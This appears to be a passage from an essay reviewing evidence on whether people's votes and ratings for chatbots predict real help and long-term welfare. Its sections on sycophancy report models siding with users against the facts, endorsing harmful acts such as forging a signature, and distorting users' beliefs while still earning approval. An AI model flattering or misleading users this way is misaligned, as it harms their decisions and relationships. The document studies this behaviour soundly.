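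These percentages are less impressive than they look. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two judges of different kinds pick the same winner on a random question, and two judges will often do so when one model is much stronger. Arena's voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B about 79% of the time. If a voter and an expert each chose GPT-4 Turbo that often without reading the answers, they would still agree in 0.79² + 0.21², or 67%, of cases. So the study is decent evidence that crowds and experts favour the same model, but much weaker evidence that a voter can tell when the weaker model has given the better answer.

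Experts also judge by reading, as voters do. If both miss a subtle legal error in a fluent letter, they will agree about the letter. Campbell and Fiske's approach is most informative when the methods have little in common, because such methods are less likely to share mistakes.

Tests with right answers have less in common with votes, so Compar:IA's correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the strongest support here for premise 3. The ranking also correlated 0.75 with results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. French voters' preferences do carry information about what models can do. But voters who responded only to good writing could produce a similar correlation, which is a problem under the causal account of validity.

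## Whether people prefer the answers that help them succeed

Premise 4 requires that the answers people judge more helpful help them more. The tests whose results agree with French voters' choices measure what a model can do by itself, but the housing charity needs to know what a tenant can do with the model's answer. Researchers can study the premise by asking people which of two answers they prefer and then recording how well people do with each. This is easiest with tasks that take minutes and have a right answer, because researchers can check success at once and little else has time to affect it.

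### Choosing a criterion

Even a sensible criterion, such as whether the tenant's landlord paid within three months, can be noisy and incomplete. Noise makes every predictor of success look weaker, as Spearman's formula implies. A criterion that leaves out part of what counts as success can also make a chatbot look better or worse than it is.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million records of work at 718 firms and found that AI coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but that the firms' output of software rose by less. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and asked for more revisions. Coding speed alone is an incomplete measure of an agent's performance because it leaves out this extra work.

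Workers' own reports show a similar gap. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported a 3-fold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes this difference to people using AI for tasks that it does quickly but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project does not need.

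### An experiment with 600 plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested premise 4 more directly than any other study discussed here. They collected 150 mathematics problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts, choosing ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans, each listing steps towards the answer without revealing it.

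The researchers recruited 126 people from university courses and online forums. Most of them read both plans for a question and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes, with a calculator for mathematics and a search engine for trivia. The website recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. Participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

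Random assignment matters here because better problem-solvers might tend to pick short plans. If users had worked with the plans they picked, short plans could then have looked helpful even if they made no difference.

The design also gives preferences a fair chance, because it asked users which plan would help them, and not which they liked.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for a question, since after the first attempt they would know the answer. Each plan therefore had its own small group of users, and a plan that happened to go to the stronger ones would look better than it was. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different questions. Its basic formula here is:

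P(user j is right with plan i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

In this formula, θⱼ is the user's skill and βᵢ is the difficulty of the question when someone follows that plan. The number γᵢ sets how sharply success depends on skill. When γᵢ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question as the two competitors.

Suppose two plans for the same question both have a difficulty of 0 and a γ of 1. Users with a skill of 1 will succeed 73% of the time, and users with a skill of −1 will succeed 27% of the time. If one plan went only to the strong users and the other only to the weak ones, the plans' raw success rates would be very different. But the strong users will also have done better on other questions. The method uses those results to estimate each user's skill, and so gives the two plans equal ratings.

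Balepur and colleagues added a similar formula for the time users took when they were right, and fitted one difficulty value to both accuracy and time. Within each pair, they counted the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful. They reached the same conclusions using simple averages of accuracy and time.

### What people picked and what helped

The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would score 50%, and a tie counts as half.

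| Method of picking a plan | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

With 150 pairs in each subject, these figures have a standard error of about 4 points. The true rate for users' votes could be from 44% to 60% in mathematics and from 48% to 64% in trivia. Most differences between the rows are too small to interpret. In trivia, however, all six reward models agreed with users' votes (60% to 66% of pairs) more often than they picked the plan that helped. Mathematics showed no such consistent gap.

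Balepur and colleagues checked whether people pick the plan that works best for them personally, even if most users reject it. They compared users who happened to receive the plan they had picked with users who received the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast.

Users' votes did follow some simple features of the text. The number of steps, the length of each step, word overlap with the question, variety of vocabulary and readability together explained 12% of the variation in votes in mathematics and 14% in trivia. The same features explained none of the variation in helpfulness in mathematics and 5% in trivia. Users favoured plans with fewer steps in both subjects, unlike the voters elsewhere who reward length. In trivia they were right to do so, because shorter plans also helped more. (Some of the gap between votes and helpfulness is an artefact, since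 no feature of a plan can predict the luck of the people who tried it.)

### A plan that users misjudged

One mathematics problem describes a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. How many three-point shots does she average per game?

One plan uses season totals. Free throws account for 4 × 15 = 60 points and two-point shots for 5 × 2 × 15 = 150, which leaves 135 of her 345 points. That makes 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game. The other plan uses per-game averages. She averages 345 / 15 = 23 points, with 4 from free throws and 10 from two-point shots. The remaining 9 points come from 3 three-point shots.

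Most users preferred the season plan, but only 30% of those who tried it got the right answer first time, compared with 100% for the single-game plan. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the more familiar method, because people often learn to add before they divide. The single-game plan also keeps the numbers small, which users may not have appreciated until they did the calculations.

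Both plans are correct, so a fact-checker would have no reason to choose between them. This seems to be common. When the researchers examined 100 failed attempts with especially unhelpful plans, most of the failures came from people or GPT-4o carrying out a correct step badly. For example, one trivia plan told users to search for the film director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit". Five users typed in that phrase, and the search engine returned an irrelevant page about his film *John Carter*. Users had preferred this plan to one that said "major films", which worked every time. They could hardly have foreseen the search result.

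### How luck limits agreement

Only about seven people tried each plan, so luck affected which plan in a pair counted as more helpful. Suppose one plan leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. With seven attempts each, the better plan would come out ahead in 79% of such pairs, counting ties as half. A user who always picked the better plan would appear to be right only 79% of the time.

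More generally, let q be how often users pick the truly better plan and r how often the experiment identifies it correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the observed agreement a is:

a = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Solving for q shows how good users' choices might really have been:

| True success rates of the two plans | Highest possible agreement | Users' true accuracy, mathematics | Users' true accuracy, trivia |
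|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 79% | 53% | 60% |
| 75% and 65% | 66% | 56% | 68% |

These corrections are rough. They ignore sampling error in the original percentages, as well as the data on speed and skill, which probably made the study's verdicts more reliable than the corrections assume. But they show that users may have been better judges than 52.0% and 55.7% suggest, especially in trivia.

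Even so, their choices would have helped them only a little. If users picked the better trivia plan 60% of the time and it raised success by 20 points, their preferred plans would beat their rejected ones by only 4 points on average (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20). If they were right 68% of the time but the better plan raised success by only 10 points, the advantage would again be about 4 points. In mathematics it would be about 1 point on either assumption. Advantages this small would be easy to miss when comparing users who received their preferred plan with users who did not.

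### Close alternatives

Both plans in a pair came from the same capable model, and the researchers checked the plans by hand, so few pairs can have contained one excellent plan and one hopeless one. Correlations shrink when researchers study only similar cases, an effect psychometricians call *range restriction*. For example, if a university admits only applicants with top marks in an entrance test, the marks may barely predict its students' grades, even if they would have predicted grades well among all applicants.

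If r is the correlation across the full range, and u is the spread of quality in the restricted group divided by the spread in the full range, then the correlation in the restricted group is:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. Suppose that judged help correlates 0.6 with real help across all the answers a tenant might see. Among answers that vary a quarter as much in quality, the correlation falls to 0.18.

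The effect is just as large when people choose between two plans. A user who estimates each plan's chance of success with a typical error of 20 points will pick the better plan 57% of the time if the true chances differ by 5 points, and 92% of the time if they differ by 40. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, so people who choose at near chance between similar plans may still be able to tell a good model from a bad one.

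Balepur and colleagues argue that the plans did differ, because the better plan in each pair had clearly higher accuracy. But they decided which plan was better after seeing the results. Two identical plans with a true success rate of 70% would differ by about 20 points on average after seven attempts each, just by luck. So we can't tell from this comparison how much the plans really differed.

Older research on software fits the idea that preference is a better guide when differences are large. Hornbæk and Law's correlation of 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction is about as weak as the result for plans. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the more satisfied of two people would be the more effective one about 55% of the time. In 1994, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy compared whole systems, using averages over many users, and found a strong association between performance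 and satisfaction, though in many cases users preferred the system they performed worse on.

This is somewhat reassuring for the charity if it is choosing between a weak chatbot and a strong one, but less so for a developer training a model, because preference training often compares several answers from one model to the same request. The models at the top of the Arena leaderboard are also closely matched. In such cases, the evidence from plans suggests that votes are a weak guide to which answer will work.

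### Programmers who felt faster

In software development, researchers can compare how much a tool seems to help with how much it measurably helps on real work. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. According to METR's later survey report, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average.

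The trial compared work with and without access to AI, so it is not direct evidence about choices between two models. It does show that experts can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even on familiar work.

The slowdown estimate is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had been in the original trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less time to 9% more).

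*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why these estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

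Those expectations may have been partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. So people can be wrong about how much a tool helps and still have some idea of where it helps more. This is encouraging for preference scores, which only have to get the order right. But the difference is small, and the developers were comparing their own tasks, which they may understand better than they understand competing models.

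METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models, as preference scores do. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI and the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks they most wanted AI help with. If participants also rated their model, researchers could test whether the ratings reflect gains of this size.

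### Coding assistants with different strengths

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, collected both ratings and results. They gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve short coding problems, either alone or with one of seven assistants built on four kinds of model. Some assistants completed code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The models ranged from the small CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4o, so range restriction was less of a concern than in the study of plans.

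Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per problem. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, CodeLlama 34B saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, although only the saving for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. Programmers using CodeLlama 7B took 10 seconds longer than those without AI. Yet programmers rated the 7B model more helpful than the 34B model, at 4.2 out of 10 compared with 3.3. They also accepted only 5% of the 34B model's suggestions, compared with 9% for the 7B model and 15% for GPT-3.5.

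Users' comments suggest why the 34B model was unpopular. Its suggestions often ignored the surrounding code or came in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies. The model still saved time despite these faults.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but the evidence is weak because they compared only four kinds of model. The GPT models got the highest ratings and did save programmers time, so most of the mismatch between preference and performance comes from the 34B model. Each assistant also had only about 25 to 35 users, and the researchers tested GPT-4o later, without random assignment.

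The researchers also checked whether code that programmers had accepted was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and this measure matched the time savings better. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than those from the 7B model. Programmers have only glanced at a suggestion when they accept it, but after keeping it for a minute they have had a chance to see whether it works.

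Users' satisfaction can also depend on how an assistant behaves during the work. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 33 people fixed software faults with one of three unnamed coding agents. It attributes users' higher satisfaction with the researchers' own agent more to its skill in interacting with them than to its ability to solve problems. This is only weak evidence because the study was so small.

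### Ratings that depend on expectations

Arena hides models' names, but a customer who presses a thumbs-up button usually knows which chatbot she is using. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge matters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people one of six models and a web page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Participants rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after using it to recreate an image, write a message for a job application, and invent funny meanings for sets of letters.

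People who read the flattering description rated the model higher at first, and some of the gap remained after they used it. The description did not affect the quality of what they produced, which depended on the model they actually used.

People's performance hardly predicted how their ratings changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither differed clearly from zero. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 and 0.50), as was the change in their confidence about working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

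The criterion was again noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. This noise must partly explain the lack of a link between performance and ratings, although the same grades distinguished better models from worse ones. The study also measured changes in a rating of one model rather than choices between two, so it is stronger evidence against star ratings and satisfaction surveys than against blind votes.

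### Students and their tutors

Testing students before and after tutoring gives researchers a convenient criterion for whether it helped. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 students an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, between two tests modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with AI tutors than with the videos. The gains from AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent.

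The researchers also asked 51 expert tutors to make 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans and practice problems by different models. Here preferences did predict an outcome, since students disputed fewer of the answers supplied by the models whose practice problems the experts preferred (rank correlation of 0.77 across models). However, these judges were experts applying stated criteria, including accurate answers. Students may also dispute correct answers, and they may learn little from problems they don't dispute.

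Experts did not always prefer the models that taught best. They preferred lesson plans and problems from Anthropic's models, especially Opus, but among the top quarter of mathematics students, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini tutors. Northcutt and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it covers only part of the sample.

In a British trial, tutors' opinions and pupils' results both favoured AI-supported tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that pupils who had AI-supported help with one unit answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone, though the margins of error overlap. The tutors who supervised the AI liked its suggestions, and one was disappointed to get a session without them.

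Students can also enjoy their work more and learn more from it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in at most 35 minutes. Students allowed to use AI enjoyed the work 11% more and scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher.

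This was an average over different ways of using AI. Some students mainly had it write for them, and they handed in better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. Although they were only a handful of people (9% of the AI users), they resemble the student who votes for a finished calculus solution.

Enjoyment is a less reliable guide when learning takes effort. In a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, Harvard physics students attended one class in which they worked on problems themselves and another in which they listened to a polished lecture. They scored higher on a test after working on the problems but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Voters who judge explanations by how easy they are to follow may make the same mistake.

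### What people can learn from using an answer

Most users in these studies who misjudged an answer did so before they had tried it. Experience sometimes improves people's judgment. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had used AI how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the others how much it would have changed theirs. The users' average estimate was close to the measured effect, while the non-users expected far too much. Programmers' decisions to keep code were also a better guide than their decisions to accept it.

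But METR's developers had used AI throughout the trial and still overestimated its effect. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it. Similarly, if the landlord pays, the tenant learns that the letter she sent was good enough, but not whether the other one would have got her money back sooner.

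## Whether approval tracks users' welfare over time

A programmer can often check a piece of code within minutes, but the effects of personal advice may take months to appear. The tenant's letter might get her money back but lose her a good reference months later. Premise 4 requires people's judgements of help to predict such delayed effects too, even though the effects come after the vote and the user may never connect them with the answer.

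### Why a rating cannot contain later effects

Testing the *predictive validity* of votes would mean comparing them with how the voters are doing months later, but companies seldom have the data to do this. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with the original problem.

When the tenant votes, the best she can do is forecast. The eventual effect of an answer on her life, W, has two parts:

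W = F + S

F is the best possible forecast from what she knows when she votes. S is the surprise, the part that nobody could predict from that knowledge. The surprise is uncorrelated with everything she knows at the time, so it is also uncorrelated with her vote. This limits how well votes can predict the outcome:

correlation between votes and W ≤ √(variance of F / variance of W)

If a user's knowledge can predict a quarter of the variation in how answers turn out, the correlation between her ratings and those outcomes can't exceed √0.25, or 0.5, even if she uses that knowledge perfectly.

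Pooling thousands of votes cancels out chance surprises, such as a landlord who moves abroad and never pays. But it doesn't correct errors that voters share, including their failure to foresee effects that one model causes repeatedly, such as people losing friends by following advice that felt fair.

Users can foresee some later effects. Someone who has regretted sending angry emails may give a lower rating to a chatbot that offers to write another. Researchers therefore have to find out how often approval fails to match later welfare.

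### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant, is a good test case because it can please people immediately and harm them later. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 11,587 requests and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

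Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The rates for everyday advice and harmful acts count only answers that took a clear side. The median model did so on just 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so the rates don't describe a typical answer.

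Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

| Effect of agreement, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
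|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the agreeable advice about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use the model again. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". It would therefore rank first on preference scores but last on participants' willingness to repair the relationship.

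Whether being less willing to apologise is bad for the user depends on who was at fault. A crowd had judged this for the imagined disputes, where participants had no relationship to lose, but nobody had established whether participants owed an apology in the real conflicts. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not later behaviour. They compared agreement with criticism, so the results don't show what effect impartial advice would have had. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took "neutral" answers as agreement, which made it hard to test impartial advice.

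### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added an impartial model and followed people for longer. Their results cover 1,364 American adults, most of whom were randomly assigned a model that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those assigned a model had twelve conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

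Participants found the agreeable model more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better and more understood after talking to it. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7) than people who talked to the neutral model (5.70).

One possible reason is that the agreeable model made people expect more from human company. People who used the neutral model felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the agreeable model the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction, though this kind of analysis can't prove causation. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to an agreeable model expected that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort.

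The harm was small, and most other measures showed none. The agreeable and neutral groups did not clearly differ in time spent with others, how well other people understood them, or intellectual humility. Emotional well-being was similar across the three models. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure social satisfaction but listed it as exploratory, which makes this one finding less convincing. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether either group was worse off than people who used none.

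The same researchers asked another 500 people to try all three kinds of model briefly, without labels, and choose one to keep talking to. A majority (54.6%) chose the agreeable one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their chosen model gave the most useful advice. Their choices seem to have been sincere reports of which conversation they liked, and a developer would be wrong to read them as judgments about which model gave better advice.

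### Does a warning help?

If people overrate sycophantic advice because they don't notice the flattery, a warning might correct their ratings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a model that took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw one saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

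The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and also made it seem less objective and people less willing to return to it. The stronger warning lowered ratings of the answers' quality by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither warning had a clear effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or intended to repair the relationship.

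The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The stronger warning lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations. This effect was not statistically significant, but it was close in size to the significant effect on perceived objectivity (0.11). The result for willingness to repair the relationship supports the title better, since the stronger warning changed it by only −0.01.

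The result means that approval ratings can fall while the advice and most of its influence stay the same. Morabito and colleagues found a similar effect when they described one model as better or worse than it was. A developer who added such a banner and saw ratings drop could not conclude that users were getting worse advice, or that the advice now did less harm.

### Half a million rated conversations

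Experiments with paid participants do not show what customers approve of in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The study used another Claude model to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In such conversations, Claude might, for example, confirm that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a romance for the user to send.

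Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received more approval than average. Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have made a value judgement or taken an action that did not fit their own values.

The way the researchers detected harm could produce much of the pattern that suggests users approve of harm until they notice it. They often recognised distorted actions from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret an answer will naturally rate it lower. They recognised false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. The study is better evidence that users can approve of conversations that mislead them than of how often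 approval and harm go together.

The data have other limits. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. They saw no alternative answers, so they might have liked a more careful one even better. People who seek reassurance may also be more likely to press thumbs up, whatever the reply. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern across topics, so topic is less likely to explain the result, but users can differ in many other ways.

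Serious cases were rare in a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, and 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. The second figure does not count people who never returned to report what happened. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

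The average approval rate would therefore barely change even if every misled user pressed thumbs down. If 48 users in 100,000 switched from approval to disapproval, the average would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. To find these cases, a developer has to look at the relevant conversations separately.

### Trials of chatbot use and well-being

Several randomised trials have measured how people feel after days or weeks with a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the largest discussed here, also tested whether first impressions last. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned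 people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A vote after one conversation would have correctly picked the warmer model but greatly overstated how much people would prefer it a month later.

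The extra warmth did not detectably improve emotional or social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over a month. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded over the weeks.

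Ratings of helpfulness matched the health results better than ratings of how engaging or likeable the model was. Participants found warm and cold models equally helpful, and their health was about the same. Those who discussed personal matters initially liked the model more than those who discussed politics, but over the month they found it 4.3 points less helpful and ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is encouraging for premise 4 because it suggests that people can separate help from charm when asked about help directly. However, it rests on only two comparisons, and in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic model more helpful while becoming less satisfied with their social lives.

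The only sign of a benefit was that people who discussed politics with the chatbot for a month had better emotional health than a separate group who had used it only once. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to these two groups at random, so something else may explain the difference.

In the OpenAI–MIT trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treated the time users spent with a chatbot as another sign of how much they liked it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did time with other people. Without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of these changes.

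People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for how they had started. But they chose how long to talk, and a person having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. Comparisons between the types of chatbot, which the researchers did assign at random, are more favourable. Participants spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. After adjustment for time spent, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent. (This adjustment may flatter the voice, because the voice itself probably made people stay longer, and longer use went with worse outcomes.)

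More time with a chatbot can't by itself count as a benefit or a harm. Fang and colleagues found that the advantages of voice chatbots shrank or disappeared among heavy users, especially when the voice was neutral.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days for advice about relationships. One version used their earlier conversations, another used their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Participants found all three versions more useful and competent as the days went by. But those whose chatbot used earlier conversations or had no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

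People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts, but they also found the chatbot increasingly useful. Approval rose in all three groups, whether or not this possible side effect appeared. The groups reported similar levels of regret about what they had shared or decided. These results do not establish harm, because the trial had no group without AI, and someone who gets good advice from a chatbot may have less reason to ask a friend.

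Following a chatbot's advice doesn't guarantee a benefit. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that users' well-being did not improve.

The trials provide little evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes the average person much happier or unhappier within a month. They also show that people can prefer one chatbot to another without scoring any better on a well-being questionnaire. People may still benefit in other ways, since a chatbot can save someone an hour of paperwork without changing how lonely or depressed she is.

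### A tenant who stays content with a false belief

Each way of measuring welfare can miss a loss that the user never discovers. Suppose a landlord keeps £600 of another tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet. She tells a chatbot that the charge is probably fair, and the chatbot agrees. She presses thumbs up and stops worrying. But the inventory she signed when she moved in lists the stain, so she owed nothing. She never checks it, and three months later she is still pleased with the advice.

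A researcher could judge the chatbot by questionnaires about her well-being, by her behaviour, by whether she still endorses the advice, or by asking someone else to assess it. All four can miss her loss, and all four can also count against advice that was good:

| Criterion | Why it may miss her loss | How it may count against good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being scale | She feels fine | Accurate bad news can make people unhappy |
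| Behaviour | She drops the dispute and uses the chatbot again | A user whose problem is solved may not return |
| Later endorsement | She still thinks the charge was fair | People can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly |
| Independent judgement | A reviewer who reads only the chat never sees the inventory | A reviewer may not know what matters to the user |

Researchers can use well-being scales to study any kind of advice, but each scale covers only part of welfare. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion report to the OpenAI–MIT trial, acknowledges that emotional well-being is too broad for one study and measures only loneliness, time with others, emotional dependence and problematic use. A tenant who has lost £600 might still score well on all four measures.

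The scales are also too blunt to judge single answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,400. One answer about a carpet would probably affect well-being far less than a month of daily conversation, so a trial that finds no change provides almost no evidence about whether the answer was good.

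Behaviour is more specific, and some of it is easy to check, such as whether a landlord paid. But the same act can be good for one person and bad for another. Someone may leave a partner to escape abuse, or because a chatbot confidently misread a few text messages. Returning to a chatbot is also ambiguous. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants liked the model less over time but became more attached to it, feeling sadder when conversations ended. A company that counted return visits as satisfaction could misread these people's behaviour.

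Judging a response by whether the user endorses it later respects her own view and gives her time to see what happened. This measure would identify many of the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who sent a message Claude had written and regretted it, but it would miss most of those who adopted a false belief, because they usually went on believing it. Waiting longer helps only if the user eventually learns the truth, so the tenant with the stained carpet might give the same answer after ten years.

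An independent judge can catch mistakes that the user cannot, provided the judge has better information. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit crowd, which had no stake in the disputes but had heard only the poster's side of each one. The verdicts also reflect the norms of one online community.

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, gave a model two accounts of the same conflict, one from each party, and counted how often it found neither narrator at fault. This check exposes a model that sides with whoever is talking, even if nobody knows who was right. The rate fell from 62.9% to 26.6% after they trained models to prefer answers that everyone affected could accept. The models themselves had generated descriptions of those people and predicted what they would accept, so the training judgements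 could repeat the models' own misunderstandings. A consistent verdict can also be wrong, since a model could blame the same innocent person in both versions.

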